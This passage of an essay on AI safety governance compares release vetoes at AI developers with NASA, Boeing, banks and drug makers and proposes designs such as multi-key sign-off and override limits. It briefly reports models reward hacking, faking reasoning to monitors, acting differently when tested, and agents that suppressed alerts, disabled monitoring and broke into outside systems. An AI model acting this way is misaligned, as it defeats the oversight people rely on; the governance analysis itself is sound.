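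According to Infobae's account of the report, the sources had two main technical worries. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, even when that means getting round safety barriers. The most advanced ones also show less of their reasoning, and sometimes give false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* adds that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. If so, a safety team with plenty of time and a binding veto could still approve a dangerous model.

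Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it could "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

The anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are, and outsiders cannot examine the models. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, is better evidence of wider concern. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter was not a staff protest against management. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network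 said the signatories wanted the ability to pause rather than an immediate pause.

Some people at the two companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would comply with a veto that covered only public release, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models. Infobae's account includes no case of executives releasing a model that a safety team had refused, so the staff may be worried about decisions their companies have not yet made.

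## What happened to shared vetoes in spaceflight, aviation, banking and drug manufacture

AI developers have been making high-stakes release decisions for only a few years, and most of the records are private. For decades, other industries have required approval from certain employees before dangerous work can go ahead, and several proposals for governing AI borrow from them. Public inquiries have examined what happened when those employees objected. NASA, the US space agency, comes closest to a three-way veto. Before accepting a safety risk, it requires agreement from engineering and safety officials who don't work for the programme running the flight.

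### How the objection to Challenger disappeared

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rockets' joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast was below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past a seal. The engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm.

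NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation over the telephone. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and two engineers argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

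One of the NASA managers had said he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, which its managers gave up in about half an hour. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, found that the senior officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the original objection. Thiokol had withdrawn it before the decision reached them, so they did not have to override anyone.

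The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and they made a weaker case than they could have. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched in both warm and cold weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

Participants also testified that NASA had seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally demanded proof that it was safe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. An unclear test result leads to Heron's release if the safety team has to prove that it is dangerous, but holds it back if product has to prove that it is safe.

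### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's internal records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She attributed the accident to the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept something that departs from its original standard.

The shuttle booster's design assumed that hot gas would never damage an O-ring, but on the second flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had enough margin, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. When the next flights came back safely, their conclusion looked sound. They judged later and worse damage against what they had already accepted, rather than against the original design. Each step had a technical justification and the proper paperwork, so the people involved didn't think they were lowering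 a standard.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a flaw destroyed an average of one flight in 25, the shuttle would still have had about a 38 per cent chance (0.96²⁴) of making its 24 safe flights before Challenger. An AI company that had released five models, each with a one-in-25 chance of causing a disaster, would have an 82 per cent chance (0.96⁵) of a clean record.

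The same drift could happen with Heron. Suppose the company originally requires that no known trick get past the model's biological safeguards. Testers find one that works 1 per cent of the time, the company releases Heron anyway, and nothing bad happens. The successor's safeguards fail 2 per cent of the time, and reviewers compare that with 1 per cent instead of zero.

In the commission's account, managers ignored a danger that engineers understood, so a firmer veto for the engineers would have stopped the launch. Vaughan argues that the engineers had also come to regard damaged seals as normal, in which case they would have approved the flights even with a veto. The commission's account better fits the night before the launch, while Vaughan's better fits the previous five years, when engineers did help to justify flying with damaged seals. A company that takes both accounts seriously would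 give the veto to someone outside the group that builds the model, and have that person compare each model with the original standard.

### What the Columbia board recommended

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and the programme had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

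The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, because after the Challenger accident the Rogers commission had criticised a "silent safety" system weakened by budget cuts. The reforms that followed had eroded within 17 years, even though people at NASA knew why they existed.

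The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) proposed, as its main organisational remedy, an independent authority responsible for all technical requirements and any waivers to them. According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and only the authority could grant waivers. It would also independently verify launch readiness. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal.

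The authority would also decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". This power addresses Vaughan's problem more directly than a launch veto does, because a programme that can reclassify foam strikes as routine will rarely need anyone's permission to fly with them.

### NASA's three technical authorities

NASA first put an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group that checked the agency's preparations for flying again judged that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a report carried by SpaceRef. Other observations published by SpaceRef blamed leadership failings for making the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary.

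NASA later divided the role among three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that all three sit outside the programmes, which control schedules and budgets. Programme, engineering and safety correspond roughly to product, engineering and safety at an AI company. But the engineers who design a spacecraft day to day don't hold technical authority, so the equivalent of NASA's engineering authority at the company that built Heron would be a senior engineer from outside the Heron team.

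NASA (2024), an interim directive that took effect that December, requires the responsible technical authorities to formally concur, on the technical merits, with any decision that leaves some risk to safety or mission success. If the risk is to people, the safety organisation must also agree that it is acceptable, the people taking the risk must consent, and the programme manager must accept it. A crewed flight with a known residual risk therefore needs more consents than a three-way veto.

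The technical authorities get their funding independently of the programme, and managers at their own NASA centre sign their performance appraisals. This gives them more protection than members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have, since those members depend on the chief executive for reappointment. However, a programme manager must agree to the appointment of the programme's engineering authority, and so has some say over who checks the work.

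NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) describes an original proposal to narrow the scope of formal technical authority, which could have weakened this arrangement. After considering comments, NASA kept the existing scope and the independent funding.

### What happens when someone at NASA dissents

Anyone on a NASA team who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The account goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above. Management must give the dissenter a written decision and keep it in the programme's records. The dissenter can then appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs NASA. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) makes the technical authorities responsible for guiding these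 disputes through the process.

Under older guidance in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's direction on its own requirements is binding on the programme. A programme that disagrees can appeal, and the Administrator settles the final appeal, so the technical authority has a veto that someone more senior can override. The result in the hardest cases therefore depends on one person, as it does when a chief executive settles disputes between product and safety.

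NASA's written trail is an advantage over the arrangements at AI developers. OpenAI documents its advisory group's recommendations, but its framework doesn't give an individual safety researcher the right to a written answer from two levels up. Overriding an objection at NASA also takes effort, because someone has to read both sides' arguments and sign a reply.

But the directive lets a programme manager "proceed at risk" while an appeal continues, if this is in the programme's interest. That is sensible when engineers can redo the work later. The clause makes no exception for irreversible steps, although the separate rule on residual risk would still require the technical authorities to concur. An AI company that copied the clause without that rule could publish Heron's weights before hearing the safety team's appeal.

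Letting people disagree with a decision while still fully supporting it spares a team long arguments over minor matters, but it also gives someone with a serious doubt a respectable way to keep quiet about it.

### The Starliner test flight

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed test flight, carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until the team recovered some of them. After it docked, NASA and Boeing spent weeks debating whether it could safely carry the crew home. NASA sent it back empty in September. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for 8 to 14 days, returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

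At first this looked like a success for the technical authorities. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that Congress created in 1968, had sat in on important meetings. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel concluded that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice". It wrote that NASA had presumed the return was risky and demanded proof that it was safe, instead of making dissenters prove it was dangerous.

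NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was much less flattering. In 66 interviews, some people told investigators they had felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. They said managers' optimistic presentations seemed more like lobbying than analysis, and one interviewee compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling in meetings, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Roberto (2026), who had earlier analysed how organisations play down ambiguous threats, highlighted the investigators' criticism of leaders at NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing for communicating "a posture of risk acceptance".

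Both accounts could be partly right. The panel looked at whether the technical authorities took part and whether NASA reached a safe decision, and both happened. The investigators asked people privately what it had been like to disagree. An outside observer in the room can easily miss objections that people have decided not to raise, and the evaluators now working with AI developers could miss them too.

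The more troubling decision came before the launch, when NASA accepted the risk of further thruster trouble "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", as quoted by The Space Review. Starliner's thrusters had already failed on both of its uncrewed test flights. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not work out how NASA had decided to waive a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew module, apparently without the necessary data. The Columbia board had wanted to take decisions about waivers away from the programme. One of the crew module's thrusters then failed on the empty return flight. If the single remaining thruster for that direction had also failed, a crew on board would have died.

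The programme had spent years under pressure to launch. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) quotes Administrator Jared Isaacman as blaming more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". For 41 months of a five-year period, the launch was supposedly less than six months away. NASA also wanted a second company to carry astronauts so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. According to NASA, Isaacman said the agency had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions.

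NASA wanted a second company partly for safety, because it would then have a backup. A safety team at an AI company could face a similar argument if the product team says that customers will stay on an older, less protected model unless Heron comes out soon. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether Heron is safe.

NASA was also able to refuse the crewed return because another capsule could bring the astronauts home. Refusing was expensive and embarrassing, but not dangerous. OpenAI likewise had other new models to sell when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

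NASA did not declare Starliner's crewed flight a mishap in 2024. The safety panel later argued that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide about the crew's return. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that Challenger and Columbia have the same classification, although the category also covers any accident causing more than $2 million in damage. AI companies have a similar problem when an event's label determines who gets to review it.

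### Technical authority in 2026

According to NASA, the safety panel's next annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with workforce, budgets and purchasing. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that departures would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. The panel also worried that buying flights as a service makes it less clear who is responsible for safety. A technical authority with full formal power still needs people who understand the hardware, and in this arrangement the contractor often understands it best.

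In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, which it said would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions" (NASA, 2026). The programme directorates would now report directly to the Administrator, while NASA's centre directors would continue to report to Kshatriya (NASA, 2026; SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026).

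This could strengthen the engineering authority, because the chief engineer is now the agency's top civil servant and the programme directorates no longer report to him. But under the 2024 rules, technical authority passed from the Administrator to the associate administrator and then to the chief engineer. Combining the last two jobs removes one of the people who could hear an engineering appeal. Kshatriya also has many other responsibilities, and overload tends to move real authority to whoever prepares the briefing. Safety and mission assurance kept its own chief, according to a later NASA leadership list.

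AI companies could copy much of what NASA does well, including independent funding, a right to a written answer, and the rule that a programme may not grant its own waivers. They would find it harder to copy the technical basis for a refusal. NASA's engineers could say that Starliner's thrusters might run hotter than their qualification limits, because those limits had been set in advance. An AI safety team often has to judge a model without agreed tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. NASA's astronauts also knowingly consent to the remaining risk, while most of the people an AI model could harm have no part in the decision.

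### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees decide on its behalf whether an aircraft meets some of the rules. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they reported to it. From 2009, a broader delegation let Boeing select the employees, who reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people came to work under this arrangement. They could refuse to find that an aircraft met the rules, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

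The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a result he considered potentially catastrophic. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

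The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, but the survey is still unusually direct evidence because Boeing asked the employees itself.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. A 2020 law had already required the FAA to approve them individually and prohibited interference with their work. In 2024, an expert panel set up under that law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in pay decisions and furlough rankings.

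In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for alleged violations. The agency said one employee had pressed a colleague with delegated sign-off authority to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is right, a binding veto with legal protection didn't prevent the pressure, but it did give the regulator grounds to act.

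Safety reviewers at AI developers have the same conflict of interest as these Boeing employees, and usually less legal protection. A formal right to refuse doesn't help much if a manager can quietly lower someone's ranking a year after they use it.

Aviation has a second check that AI developers mostly lack. Boeing's reviewers apply published airworthiness standards, and the FAA can take back the power it delegates. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and only partly restored that power in 2025. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators give them access to its models and monitoring, but that access doesn't include the power to withhold a certificate.

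### Whether strong risk officers made banks safer

Accident inquiries look mainly at failures, so they can't show whether organisations with stronger safety functions do better on average. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to answer a similar question for banks in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013).

They built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at 72 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies. It covered whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the banking experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. In the terms used earlier, the index mostly measures standing, which is part of real authority, and does not directly measure veto power.

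They focused mainly on tail risk, the size of a bank's losses on very bad days. They measured it as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

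This is better evidence than a collection of accidents, because it includes banks where little went wrong. It also suggests that a strong risk function need not make a company less profitable. Cautious banks may earn less than reckless ones in good years, but they did better in the crisis.

The study doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case copying only the appointment would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for constant differences between banks but can't fully account for a board that becomes more cautious and then strengthens its risk function. They also used statistical methods designed to reduce this problem, but no one assigned risk officers to banks at random.

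An AI developer could measure many of the same things, such as whether the head of safety is an executive, how that person's pay compares with the head of product's, and whether any directors have the expertise to question a test result. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put safety under an executive who was also responsible for research would probably lower its score on such an index, while Anthropic's choice of a co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer would probably raise Anthropic's score.

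But nobody can yet test whether a higher score makes a developer safer. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and they have not all been through the same crisis. Share prices would be a poor measure, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who don't own the shares. An AI company might also never learn that someone had used its model to plan an attack, whereas banks have supervisors who examine their books, and lenders usually find out within a few years which loans have failed.

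### Who can reject a batch of medicine

Drug manufacture has the clearest legal veto of the four industries. US regulations require every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records before a batch ships. Federal law treats a drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice as adulterated, even if the drug is harmless. A plant manager who ships a batch over the unit's refusal therefore exposes the company to legal action.

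The European Union gives a similar power to a named individual. A manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, with a relevant degree and practical experience, who certifies that each batch meets the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. The company may not release a batch without that certificate. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties. This gives them a professional reason to refuse a bad batch, since approving it could end their career, not just their current job.

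Neither arrangement makes the reviewer fully independent, because the manufacturer pays the quality unit and usually employs the Qualified Person. Under EU law, a licence holder with the right qualifications can even act as the company's Qualified Person.

For years, one of the most common findings in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of drug plants has been that the quality unit's responsibilities or procedures are not in writing, or that staff don't fully follow them. These findings suggest that a quality unit can lose much of its power because nobody maintains the procedures it depends on, though they don't show how often managers overrule the unit.

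When FDA inspectors visited an Indian plant owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals in late 2022, they found bags of torn-up records and described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight. The plant supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and hospitals ran short in 2023. The stoppage was justified, but the shortage hurt patients. A stricter quality unit could have found the problems early enough to fix them without closing the plant.

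Even honest and well-organised reviewers can miss a danger for which they have no test. In 2018, regulators discovered that some batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Several years earlier, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai had introduced a production process that could create it. Standard tests did not cover NDMA, so American quality units and European Qualified Persons approved affected batches in good faith. The FDA later criticised the manufacturer for not properly assessing the effects of the change, and its quality unit for not properly investigating complaints.

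For most batches, though, drug reviewers have an advantage over AI reviewers because they know what a good batch looks like, including how much active ingredient a tablet should contain and how to measure it. A factory also makes the same product repeatedly, so rejecting one batch removes only a small part of its output. A new AI model is more like a new production process than another batch, and it may create dangers that nobody has written a test for. Blocking its release can leave the company without its main product for the quarter.

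Drug inspections are only a partial model for AI. An FDA inspector can enter a plant and read its records, and the agency can seize drugs or block imports if the quality unit has failed. The law requires a drug manufacturer's quality unit to have the power to reject drugs, whereas California's fines for AI developers depend on frameworks that the developers write themselves.

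## Designs that keep a veto in force

By law, a drug manufacturer's quality unit can reject a batch. An AI developer that wants its safety function to have the same power mostly has to create that power itself, then protect it from the chief executive and hurried product teams. The closest arrangement to a three-way veto at a large developer dates from 28 September 2026 and covers training runs rather than releases.

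### OpenAI's three vetoes over training

Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, staff must write a safety case before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

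Two of the three seats belong to research, and product and engineering have none. Since July, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice-president of research and safety, so the head of safety could be voting alongside her own boss. If she always voted with her boss, there would be only two independent judgements, and with the error rates used earlier, the chance of letting an unsafe run continue would rise from 0.8 to 4 per cent.

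The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held by one level of management. But five independent reviewers, each wrongly objecting to one safe run in ten, would stop 41 per cent of safe runs. That may be tolerable for training, where a mistaken stop might delay work by a few days, but it would be hard to defend for every release.

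These vetoes end when training does. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive still decides whether to release the finished model.

### Blocking by default

Suppose the company that built Heron extends the idea to releases. Under its rule, Heron counts as refused until safety, product and engineering have each approved it. A reviewer who has had too little time can withhold approval, so a shorter testing period delays the launch instead of weakening the review. OpenAI's training guidelines apply the same principle to alarms. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is stricter than the August rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), under which staff were expected to pause the work themselves.

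The usual objection to a three-way veto is deadlock, but some holdups come from absence rather than disagreement. If each reviewer is independently unavailable for one release in ten, 27 per cent of releases will be held up. Giving each reviewer an equally reliable deputy whose absences are unrelated cuts that to 3 per cent.

Real disagreement is harder to deal with. Sending every dispute to the chief executive would remove the extra protection that unanimity gives, though NASA's appeals also end with one person. The company could instead let a refusal stand until the product team brings new evidence or proposes a narrower release. Some deadlocks should be left unresolved, since the older model stays in service meanwhile.

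A default against release is weak if the marketing department has already announced the date, because everyone then knows when the three functions are expected to sign. It would help to forbid announcing any date until all three have signed.

### Keys that no one person holds

A written default doesn't stop an engineer who can deploy the model alone, so the release software could require three digital signatures, each made with a key that only one function holds. Each signature would apply to a fingerprint of Heron's weights, a short code computed from the whole file. If engineers changed the weights after the safety tests, the fingerprint would change and the signatures would no longer be valid.

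This would prevent the company from testing one version of a model and releasing another. The engineering has precedents. Developers already require several people to approve access to unreleased weights, and armed forces have long required two people to act together before using a nuclear weapon.

The weak point is whoever administers the release software, since that person can usually change the signature check. Companies also tend to keep an emergency key that bypasses it. An engineer could copy the weights to a system that doesn't require signatures.

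Nuclear planners did not have to worry that a weapon would tamper with its own controls, but an AI model might. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Keys should therefore be kept on physical devices that people carry, away from any network a model can reach. Even then, a key proves that somebody signed but not that they read anything.

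### Deciding what counts as a release

None of this helps if the product team can avoid the approval process by calling Heron an experiment. A written scope rule could require approval for any change to the model's weights, its tools, or who can use it, unless someone outside the product team classifies the change as minor. The rule should also cover tests in which the model might reach outside systems, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to anyone.

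OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases, but only if someone refers them. The company could instead automatically send the scope officer a log of every deployment and have her check a random sample. If the product team wrongly labelled five updates as minor in a year and she checked one in five deployments, she would have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five (1 − 0.8⁵), though only a 20 per cent chance of catching any particular one. That may be enough to discourage mislabelling if a false label has consequences.

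An officer with too many changes to review will start exempting whole categories, and product teams will soon learn which ones.

### Overrides that carry a name

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained why they held back models and training runs in 2026, but they have not named the person who decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner and a record made before anyone acts on the decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened.

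The public would see a summary that named any executive who overrode a warning. The names of the people who objected would stay confidential, so that a junior tester could object without being punished for it later.

A compulsory report to the board and staff would ensure that they notice any override. This would make it easier for the chief executive to keep her promise not to override vetoes, provided that they would trust her less if she did.

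She could avoid signing anything by persuading the objector to withdraw, as Thiokol's managers did before Challenger, so the record should include withdrawn objections too. Naming people can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by how the person reached it rather than by its outcome.

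### A limited number of overrides

Google's reliability engineers had a similar dispute with colleagues who wanted to launch new features quickly. Their solution was the error budget, described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A service has a target, such as 99.9 per cent availability, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is an allowance that developers can use for risky launches.

Over four weeks, 0.1 per cent is about 40 minutes of complete failure. If a bad launch takes the service down for 10 minutes, the team has 30 minutes left. Once the team has used the whole budget, launches stop until the service is back within its target. Google's sample policy exempts urgent and security fixes from this freeze. It also requires a formal review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about 8 minutes. Monitoring software measures the failures, so the two sides don't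 have to argue about how bad they are.

A company could ration overrides in the same way, for example by letting the chief executive overrule one refusal a year. Suppose its three reviewers assess ten models a year, one of which is unsafe. With the earlier error rates, they would refuse between three and four models, so one override would leave two or three refusals in force. A limit of four overrides would hardly constrain her, because she could overrule all of those refusals. A limit of one also gives her a reason to hesitate, because using the override on a routine launch in February would leave her without one for the rest of the year.

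A yearly limit on overrides may make the person who holds them hesitate over the wrong launches. It makes sense to save a scarce override for the flagship model, which is the one most likely to be dangerous. An override left over in December is also tempting to use before it expires, like unspent budget.

The analogy fails because the harms differ. A web service can fail for ten minutes and recover, and Google can measure the failure to the second, but no company could allow itself even a few models a year that help someone build a weapon. An allowance of overrides makes sense only for releases that the company can reverse. The allowance should be zero for publishing weights or for releasing a model above the highest danger threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a limit on overrides.

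### The safety head's appointment, budget and pay

A veto works only if someone is willing to use it, and a company can make using it less risky for its head of safety. A board committee, not the chief executive, would appoint her and set her pay. The committee would also have to approve her dismissal and give its reasons in writing. She would serve a single term of perhaps five years, so she wouldn't have to seek reappointment, and her bonus would not depend on launch dates.

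Her budget needs a more precise definition than OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team had. If it were a fixed percentage of the company's computing each quarter, it would grow with the company, and a board member could check it in an afternoon.

The best evidence for this design comes from NASA's separately funded technical authorities and from banks with strong risk officers. Protection also has a drawback, since engineers may tell a strongly protected head of safety less.

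Protecting only her would leave the people who do the tests unprotected. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three researchers, dismissed in 2026, addressed an open letter to the board's safety committee, among others, after they had lost their jobs. The committee could have been more useful if OpenAI had needed its approval to dismiss them, because it could have read the messages that outsiders can't see.

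OpenAI's training guidelines make the senior leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. This gives those leaders a personal reason to want a sound safety case, but it may also give them a reason to call an incident minor.

### Safety cases as a condition of release

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain in a safety case why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases are established in other dangerous industries, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent. By November 2026, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes and written that its requirements slowed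 the pace of releases.

A safety case works as a veto only if someone can reject it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, gives an outside organisation that power in only one case. The case is a model that more than doubles researchers' speed, or that can complete machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Before staff use such a model, the developer must argue that it will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration of AI research. Both a governance board and a third-party organisation should approve the argument. Elsewhere in the template, outside assessment only "may inform decisions".

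The main danger is box-ticking. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote and read it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as a paperwork exercise. A competent safety case would probably have revealed the hazard that caused the fire.

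OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible answer to this, if the person who writes it doesn't need the training team's goodwill. thezvi still worries about how the guidelines list risks. An argument can address every listed risk and look complete, yet omit a danger that nobody listed.

### OpenAI's board committee and the 2025 undertakings

A chief executive can rewrite most internal rules, so some designs give the power to stop a release to a body above the chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee. Peters pointed out in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the four remaining members all sat on OpenAI's main board, so it was unclear how independent they were.

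The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. California's Rob Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and the committee became part of the Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's undertakings, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

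The undertakings also changed the directors' duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form of OpenAI's business, normally balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. If a director wants to stop Heron on safety grounds, nobody can rightly object that she owes investors the revenue. But the duty applies to directors, not to managers preparing a launch, and it has an effect only if somebody recognises that a decision is about safety.

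The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and the Foundation can also remove the company's directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. If Kolter refused a major release, most of the people with the power to replace him would also be responsible for the business that wanted it.

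OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered any of the 2026 pauses. The committee may have influenced them privately, but there is no public record of it using its power to halt a release.

The attorneys general can enforce the undertakings in court. A year after accepting the restructuring, Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The subpoena is useful pressure, but it came months after the attack.

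### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over directors than over releases. It elects a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive. That is a serious threat, but it would be slow to carry out in the week before a launch. The trust has little power over particular decisions, apart from the Risk Reports that need its approval.

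As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, its trustees had no financial stake in the company, served one-year terms and chose their own successors, so the chief executive could not appoint friendlier ones. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and thezvi read the 2026 share filing to mean that founders and employees together still can. The trust is a strong check on a chief executive who has lost the founders' support, but a much weaker one on founders who agree with each other.

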